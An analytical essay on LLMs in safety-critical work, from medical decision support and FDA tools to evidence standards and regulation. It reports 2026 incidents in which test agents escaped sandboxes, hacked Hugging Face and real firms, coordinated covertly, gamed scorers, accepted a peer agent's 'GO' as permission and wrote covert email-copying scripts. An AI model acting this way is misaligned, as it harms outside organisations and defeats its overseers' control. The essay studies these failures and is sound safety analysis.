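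*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who didn't, over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors then checked the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative figures, so if clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in 100 visits, those with it would make them in about 84. The researchers estimated that using the tool for every visit would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone.

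Penda redesigned the tool to run automatically because an earlier version relied on clinicians to ask for help, and clinicians who don't realise they have made a mistake won't ask. Managers also tracked how often clinicians left red warnings unresolved, and experienced colleagues coached those who did. The share of warnings left unresolved fell after this effort began, so an employer who buys the same model but doesn't coach its staff may get a smaller benefit.

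The result warrants caution. OpenAI supplied the model, and some of its staff worked on the study. The doctors who looked for errors had only the written records, so better notes could make the care itself look better. Patients treated with and without the tool reported similar recoveries, and the study was too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction. It didn't show that fewer errors led to healthier patients, although they should.

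Randomised trials with written cases have had mixed results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on diagnosing patients from case descriptions, either with their usual resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. In a later trial by some of the same researchers, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care, and those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher but spent around two minutes longer on each case.

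In the diagnosis study, as in Bean and colleagues', a model that could produce the right answer often failed to convey it to the people using it. Users' medical training therefore isn't enough by itself to make an LLM useful. Penda's result may have been better because its clinicians didn't have to think of the right question, since the tool checked every case and interrupted only when it detected a possible problem.

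### Prescriptions without a doctor

Utah has tested giving the software far more autonomy. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. The patient answers questions about their health, and the system either renews the prescription or refers them to a doctor. The state waived some of its usual rules to allow this.

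The pilot limits the possible harm. It covers only prescription renewals for about 190 common medicines, and excludes painkillers open to abuse, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system can work alone in that class. The company also took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

The earlier evidence is less impressive. Doctronic told the state that its AI had agreed with doctors on treatment in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, and so disagreed in four. The AI wasn't necessarily wrong in those four, but agreeing with doctors doesn't prove that it is safe. More importantly, urgent care is a different job from renewing a prescription, which depends on noticing changes such as a new pregnancy, failing kidneys or a second drug that reacts badly with the first. A patient may not think to mention these.

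The 250 reviews test the system on the right job, but they can miss rare errors. If the system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, there is about a 78% chance (0.999²⁵⁰) that 250 reviews will contain none. Common mistakes should show up, so the reviews are a sensible first stage. Finding rarer ones requires continued checks after the doctors step back, and a way to learn what happened to the patients. Delay can also harm patients, because those who run out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment may have a stroke.

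### Elsa at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines Americans can buy. In June 2025 it gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on an LLM, to help them read, write and summarise documents. Suggested uses included summarising reports of side effects and comparing drug labels. The FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, said that a pilot with scientific reviewers had been very successful and that the launch was ahead of schedule, but the announcement included no error rate.

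The following month, current and former staff told CNN that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. Some found it useful for meeting notes and email drafts, but one said that anything they didn't have time to double-check was unreliable. Makary replied that he hadn't heard those concerns and that nobody had to use the tool. The head of the FDA's AI work acknowledged that Elsa, like other LLMs, could hallucinate.

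None of this establishes that an invented study influenced a decision about a medicine. The people who noticed the errors were experts who could look up a citation and find that the study didn't exist. But checking citations takes time, and the FDA introduced Elsa to save time. A real side effect left out of a summary is also much harder to catch than an invented study, because the reviewer would have to read all the original reports to see what was missing.

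### The FAA's software is a different case

The air traffic software that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has bought from Air Space Intelligence can't serve as an example of what happens when LLMs do safety-critical work, though critics sometimes mention air traffic control as another place where the government is rushing to use AI. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract in June, describes predictive modelling and doesn't mention an LLM. One of the two connected programs, FMDS, estimates future traffic from flight plans, airline schedules and aircraft positions, so that managers at a national command centre can adjust routes and departure times. The other, SMART, looks for conflicts between schedules and the available airspace before planes take off.

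It also has a less dangerous job than the phrase "AI air traffic control" suggests. In CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, Sean Duffy gives the example of moving flights by a few minutes to prevent a delay that the software predicts 45 days ahead, and says AI will not replace controllers. A bad prediction at that stage would mostly cause delays, since controllers still keep planes apart. FMDS will also help reroute flights around storms as they happen, which brings it closer to safety-critical work. The FAA planned to start using the software in autumn 2026, and the company's chief executive says major airlines already use its technology.

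### What separates the good results from the bad

The cases that involve LLMs differ most in what happens between the model's mistake and the harm.

| Case | What the LLM did | Who could catch a mistake in time |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | Identified the cargo and helped to write the report | Officials who went back to the original intelligence |
| The public's health questions | Advised people without a doctor present | Only the patient, who usually can't |
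| Penda Health | Reviewed a clinician's decision | The clinician, who had examined the patient |
| Utah renewals | Decided whether to renew | Doctors at first, then patients and pharmacists |
| Elsa | Summarised documents for reviewers | Reviewers with time to read the originals |

Model quality can't explain the pattern, because GPT-4o helped Penda's clinicians but was also one of the models that failed to help Bean and colleagues' participants. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but how people use the model matters a great deal.

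At Penda, the clinician made a decision first and the LLM checked it for errors. If the tool missed an error, the patient was usually no worse off than without it, and a false alarm took only a few moments' thought unless the clinician accepted it. The analyst with the ship's manifest instead got the conclusion from a chatbot, and people had to find the error after the conclusion already looked official. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people are often bad at catching such errors.

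Penda also measured how clinicians performed with the software on real patients before deciding how much to rely on it. Doctronic's urgent-care figure and the exam-style results of the models in Bean and colleagues' trial came from tests of the software alone, on a different task from the one people wanted it for.

These lessons come from a handful of publicly known cases. Near-disasters leak to reporters, and companies like to publish successful trials, so nobody can work out from these cases how often LLMs fail in safety-critical work. Some hospitals may have had unreported successes with much riskier arrangements, or failures that no one has traced to the software.

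Penda's arrangement doesn't save on staff, because the clinician still does the whole job and the LLM adds a second opinion. That can make care better, but the study offers no evidence that patients would be safe if the LLM replaced clinicians.

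## Do the unauthorised actions of agents in 2026 show too little ability or too much?

In most of the medical and military cases, an LLM gave advice and people acted on it. Several times in 2026, though, agents broke into computer systems without authorisation. Some people take these incidents as proof that agents are too unreliable to use, and others as proof that agents are becoming too powerful to control.

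### What the agents did

In July OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a supplied program and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no route to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online through an internal service for installing software, which they also used as a message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. By 19 July they had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

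Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR. One of them reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. Within four hours the agents had found a general way to get the codes without solving the tasks. They most often joined the attack to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They had read a paper that led them to expect the scorer to reject codes obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check for this, so days of hacking did not raise their scores.

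OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. In each exercise, Claude had to find a hidden code on a fictional company's computers. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left Claude online. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look.

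| Model | What it had to do | Where it exceeded the task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol | Break into a supplied program | Broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Find a code at a fictional company | Attacked a real company with the same name in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems |
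| Anthropic's internal research model | The same | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped |

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems during a test. The company had missed a batch of test sessions in its original search, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

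Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, which relays an article from Science Focus, reports that an OpenAI agent allegedly accessed non-public data from Medicare, Australia's national health programme, in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a forensic investigation into whether other government systems were affected. The article doesn't say what task the agent had been given, so it is weak evidence about why the agent acted without authorisation.

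### Three things that can go wrong

Ability is what an agent can do. Obedience, as used here, is whether it stays within the limits people intended even when it could go further. Containment is whether something else stops it if it doesn't. An agent causes harm of this kind only if it is able to, disobeys, and isn't stopped, so identifying one of these as a cause doesn't rule out the other two.

Suppose an agent tries to exceed its limits in one run out of 1,000, and the sandbox stops 99% of these attempts. In 141,000 runs, one or two attempts will succeed. If a more capable agent gets past the sandbox 10% of the time instead of 1%, about 14 will succeed. Training that cuts the attempts to one in 10,000 runs would bring the number back to one or two. So people who blame different parts of the system can all be right that fixing the part they blame would have helped. They disagree mainly about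 which part will keep working as agents improve.

### Was it just bad containment?

Yann LeCun, whose objections to LLMs concern how they learn, has "zero concerns" about these incidents. He told Fortune that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI companies lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity, as Constantin reports. He thinks the agents did exactly what their developers had asked.

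OpenAI's own findings support much of this. In late May, one of its teams noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant the discovery was. OpenAI had also left off several safeguards it uses in its products. In later tests, restoring the usual ChatGPT instructions and harness cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

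LeCun is less convincing about obedience. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead. Anthropic at first described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It mentioned another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. The test deliberately gave the model internet access, so a leaky sandbox cannot explain the case.

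### Should companies recall the agents?

Gary Marcus regards agents as untrustworthy products that should be recalled. The best evidence for his view is how badly some of them judged their situation. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, but this never made it stop. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

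One OpenAI agent noted that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued. A junior employee who accepted permission from a colleague with no authority to give it would be in serious trouble, and an employer could reasonably refuse to leave such an agent unsupervised.

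But a recall is for products, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never on sale. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The Claude models in the July disclosure also ran without the safeguards that customers get, which Anthropic says would have blocked the models' actions. The incidents are good evidence against trusting the models without safeguards, but a case for recalling the products would need failures that happened with the safeguards on.

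### What the training rewarded

In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, published in The Korea Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu blames the way companies train agents, arguing that reinforcement learning on narrow scores teaches models to cheat and hide it. He quotes one of OpenAI's agents, which wrote that the attack was out of scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." He compares the result of this training to a car with an impressive engine whose steering and brakes don't work.

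That agent may have been right about its task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board during the incident. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded it.

Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. It also gave advice on how to build bioweapons in order to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. The experiment shows that flawed rewards can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't prove that they caused the real incidents. According to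 The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

Acemoglu's remedy, narrower applications with carefully chosen measures of success, has weaker support than his diagnosis. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already doing a narrow job, and a model built only for hacking could learn to cheat from the same faulty scores. Other training can go wrong too. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that training meant to help models resist malicious instructions caused this.

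### Is ability outrunning control?

In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Dario Amodei warns that a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. He says the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

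The agents were capable. They found previously unknown security flaws and divided the work among themselves. When OpenAI rebuilt the software service after an outage, the agents were back online and had a new message board by 8 July. OpenAI didn't detect them until 19 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this a significant loss of control. A UN scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for 11 days, but it could still shut down their test runs once it knew what was happening. Amodei's forecast is about agents that would be much harder to stop, and the July attack can't show how soon such agents will exist.

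Fear of such agents can also lead people to see them where there are none. After a series of technology outages in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. The companies and officials involved traced the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

### Which facts support which reading?

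| Fact | Reading it supports most |
|---|---|
| OpenAI wasn't running monitors that would have caught the agents early | LeCun's |
| An agent accepted "GO" from another agent as permission | Marcus's |
| The agents' discussions were mostly about tasks no OpenAI model had ever solved | Acemoglu's |
| The agents found unknown flaws and got back online after OpenAI rebuilt the service | Amodei's |
| Agents entered outsiders' systems without permission, and their developers found out late | All four |

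Some facts don't fully fit any of the readings. Several of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, and one wrote that it was "clearly unethical". Of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped because it had realised its target was real. Anthropic takes this as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents are weak evidence.

The incidents are also evidence against the claim that LLM agents have no real autonomy. Hundreds of agents pursued a complicated attack for days without anyone directing it, and they took more freedom than their designers had granted. But people had started the runs and chosen the goal. It is also easy to check whether a hack has worked, so agents may not be as persistent in tasks where success is harder to judge.

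The incidents also weaken the claim that agents are ready to work unsupervised, because the agents' skill didn't help them judge what they were allowed to do and made the consequences worse when they misjudged it. An incompetent agent with the same disregard for its limits would never have got out of the sandbox. The agents were therefore too capable for their containment, but they also lacked the judgement needed for the freedom they took.

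### Did the companies hold back?

OpenAI's early response was weak. It rebuilt the compromised service in July and resumed the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its post "Path to Astra", and launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

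After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had already discarded three days of training in February after seeing signs of cheating, and in April it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month. It found faults in more than 10% of the environments. These earlier precautions did not cover the tests run by outside partners, where the incidents happened.

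OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack the improved defences, and they still found ways to escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to escape while also hiding from its monitors. Testing containment this way is sensible, but the escapes make LeCun's "totally preventable" look too confident.

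OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the model in October because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI acted on those tests rather than waiting for the model to harm someone outside the company. The result also gives less reason to expect that newer models will automatically be more obedient.

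The companies do hold back when warned, but usually for days or weeks and mostly after something has gone badly wrong. They also don't always disclose what went wrong. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In October METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

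## What evidence would show that an agent is fit for a safety-critical role?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of bad results in internal tests. Showing that an agent is fit for a job where mistakes can kill takes far more evidence than deciding to shelve one, and fields such as aviation have spent decades working out how much.

### How other fields set the bar

Aviation regulators set stricter limits on how often a failure may occur when it would do more harm. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises aircraft makers on how to meet US safety rules, uses such limits.

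| Worst effect of the failure | Highest tolerable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: discomfort and possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Aircraft makers must also make sure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A single computer without a backup is therefore not enough, even if it is very reliable.

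Nobody can measure a software error rate of one in a billion, so the aviation industry's software standard, DO-178C, relies on how developers write and test the code. For the most critical software, they have to trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and test every condition that could change a decision. LLM developers can't do this, because they can't point to the weights that contain a rule such as "never exceed the maximum dose".

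Many industries also use safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place, with evidence for every claim. For an agent that renews prescriptions, one claim might be that no patient gets more than the maximum dose, and the evidence could be an ordinary program that blocks higher doses. Another claim might be that the agent refers patients with new symptoms to a doctor, and the evidence for that would have to come from trials. Safety cases suit LLM agents fairly well, because the evidence can cover the surrounding software and staff as well as the model.

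But people can write a safety case without properly checking that the system is safe, so someone independent has to try to prove the case wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found the aircraft's safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that it was safe anyway.

### How many clean trials are enough?

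Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent. The chance of n cases in a row without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For 95% confidence, a tester needs the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives pn = 2.996, so the upper limit on the failure rate is

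p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 billion hours | 1 in a billion per hour |

Even if doctors found no mistakes in the 250 renewals they review for each class of medicine in Utah's pilot, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%.

Running 30,000 trials is possible but takes a lot of work. If a doctor needs ten minutes to judge each one, the judging takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. The test is also hard for good agents to pass. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a mistake, and it would need an error rate of about 1 in 43,000 to have an even chance. Testers can allow one mistake if they run about 47,000 trials.

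Three billion hours, however, is about 342,000 years. Even 10,000 copies of a system running day and night would need 34 years.

### Why testing can't reach the strictest levels

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways to shorten such tests. They first considered extrapolating from the bugs already fixed. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the strictest level. But each remaining bug shows up less often than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

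Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that testers can't establish independence at the strictest reliability levels, because observing the joint failures would take as long as measuring the system's reliability directly.

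Their calculations are more encouraging for systems that make few decisions. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has many chances to fail in an hour. For a system that makes one decision a day, about 16 months of tests, each taking a tenth of a second, could show that it meets the strictest level. Many agents make few enough decisions to be tested this way, but a program would have to judge their answers because a person, such as a doctor checking a prescription, couldn't do it in a tenth of a second.

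The same problem affects self-driving cars. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

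A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, points out that a fleet of 100,000 cars, instead of 100, could cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years if each car drove for an hour a day. But that would mean putting 100,000 cars on the road before anyone knows how often they kill people.

### What makes LLM agents harder to test

The formula 3/n assumes that the trials resemble real use. An agent's users can type anything, so its failure rate depends on what they ask. Suppose an agent fails on one in 100 questions about drug interactions and never fails on anything else. If such questions make up 1% of its work, its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the agent moves to a ward where they make up 10%, the rate rises to 1 in 1,000, although the agent hasn't changed.

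Trials may no longer apply after an update, because a new model, or even a new prompt, can change how an agent behaves. A hospital that received a new model every three months would have to run about 330 trials a day to complete 30,000 before the next model arrived. It could keep the old model for longer, but only while the supplier still offered it.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. If one doctor misunderstands a guideline, other doctors may get it right, but an agent used in a thousand hospitals could make the same mistake in all of them at once. Adding a second agent to check the first may not help much. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs, and that agents can reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently.

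Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, but if it does, 30,000 trials without a failure could reveal little about how it behaves in real use. Mistaking real use for a test can also be dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems after concluding that it was in a simulation.

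Testers can reduce several of these problems with a shadow trial, in which the agent handles real cases alongside the staff but nobody acts on its answers. The cases are then as varied as real work, and the model has few signs that it is in a trial. However, a shadow trial can't show how staff will react to the agent's advice.

### Can a human checker make up the difference?

The usual remedy is to have a person check the agent's work. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of 1,000. A checker who catches nine out of ten of these mistakes will miss one in every 10,000 cases, while a checker who catches six out of ten will miss one in every 2,500. Safety therefore depends as much on the checker's catch rate as on the agent's error rate, and experiments on automation bias suggest that the catch rate can be low.

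In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that usually alerted them to important events. These students responded correctly to 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students who had no computer.

Expertise protects people somewhat against automation bias, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans to classify, along with suggestions they believed came from an AI.

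| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 members of the public in nine countries a military task in which they had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. An introductory course could therefore make staff trust AI more without making them better at judging its advice.

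*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. All of them diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those whose advice had no errors. This shows that the training did not protect the doctors from bad advice, but not whether they would have done better with no advice at all.

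Checking works best when the checker can do the job well without the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance where people were better than the AI and reduce it where the AI was better. It also helps if checkers have information that didn't come from the AI and reach their own view first, as the clinicians at Penda Health did.

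As an agent improves, its remaining mistakes can become harder to catch. If an agent makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 cases and somebody checks 50 cases a day, the checker will see a mistake about once every 200 working days and may have stopped looking by then. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into luggage scans. A hospital could similarly plant known errors among an agent's prescriptions to keep staff alert and measure how many errors they catch.

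One reason Zou and colleagues give for keeping a person involved is legal responsibility, which is hard to assign when a fully autonomous agent does harm. Naming a supervisor formally assigns it. But blaming supervisors who have a few seconds to approve each decision is unfair and doesn't make the patient any safer.

### Waymo's staged introduction

Testing in advance can't settle whether a system is safe enough, so Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, is the best example of a company that gradually gave a system more freedom.

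| Period | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2015 | 1.3 million miles, nearly all with a trained driver ready to take over | 11 crashes, and too few miles to compare injuries |
| To early 2023 | 1 million miles with nobody driving | 2 collisions serious enough to report to the police |
| To March 2026 | 220 million miles with nobody driving | 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers |
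| To June 2026 | 270 million miles with nobody driving | 95% fewer |

The 2023 figures come from Waymo (2023), and the latest from Waymo's own safety page, which also reports an 82% reduction in crashes that injure anyone. Waymo's data to March imply about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 50. Three is a small number, but the version of the formula for three failures gives an upper limit of about eight, which would still be 84% fewer than 50.

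At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would lead to about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would barely show that Waymo's cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Quartz (2026) reports other limits, including that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo also makes the comparison itself, though its research has passed peer review and it must report crashes to federal authorities. The total mileage also covers many versions of the software.

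The record is still strong evidence that a machine can do a safety-critical job without a person approving each action. An LLM agent could go through similar stages, first running in a shadow trial, then preparing decisions for a person to approve, and later acting alone where a mistake would do the least harm. But Waymo had two advantages that many agents lack. Crashes are easy to notice, and police have decades of data on how often people have them. Few hospitals know how often their own staff prescribe the wrong drug, and a wrong prescription can go unnoticed for months.

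### Should fully autonomous agents exist at all?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should never give up all control, even to an AGI. The paper ranks agents by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, picks tools and decides when to continue. A fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond any limits set in advance.

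Mitchell and colleagues find that risks to safety, security and privacy all grow with autonomy, and they see no clear benefit from the highest level. Their main argument is that developers can block dangerous actions if they control all the code an agent can use, for example by cutting off communication with outsiders, but an agent that writes new code can create security breaches its developers never imagined. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July when they turned a service for installing software into a message board.

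They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for checking a machine against independent evidence, but a weaker one about the freedom to write code, because a much simpler system caused the alarm.

Critics can reply that risk depends on the role. An agent that can write any code, but only on an isolated computer with copies of files, can do little damage. A model that only chooses between two paths could kill thousands of people if one path launches a missile, yet it would be near the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, saying that the risk of a semi-autonomous system depends on its tasks and on how people are involved. Waymo's record doesn't refute their position, since its cars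 drive unsupervised but don't write their own software.

A buyer does better to start with the harm an agent could do, then decide how much freedom the evidence supports. Restricting the agent's role can also make the evidence easier to get. For example, if a separate program blocks every dangerous drug dose, the agent's remaining mistakes do less harm, and a few thousand trials may be enough instead of millions.

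### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed general rules. Its high-risk category includes AI that helps keep electricity supplies and road traffic safe, and AI that decides which emergency patients need care first. Sellers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, test for accuracy and robustness, and report serious incidents. They must also design them so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. For most uses on its list, sellers assess their own compliance. The Act sets no maximum failure rate and exempts purely military systems.

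These duties aren't yet in force. An amendment has moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives companies and standards bodies more time to prepare, but it also gives hospitals more than a year to adopt agents before the new duties protect their patients. Older laws on medical devices and defective products still apply.

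The United States has no equivalent general law and regulates by product. The FDA can treat software that diagnoses or treats patients as a medical device, and makers can ask it to approve a plan for future updates, which partly addresses the problem of changing models. But US law exempts some software that advises doctors, provided they can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. The exemption relies on doctors to catch the software's mistakes. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, even radiologists with extensive experience missed more than half of such mistakes.
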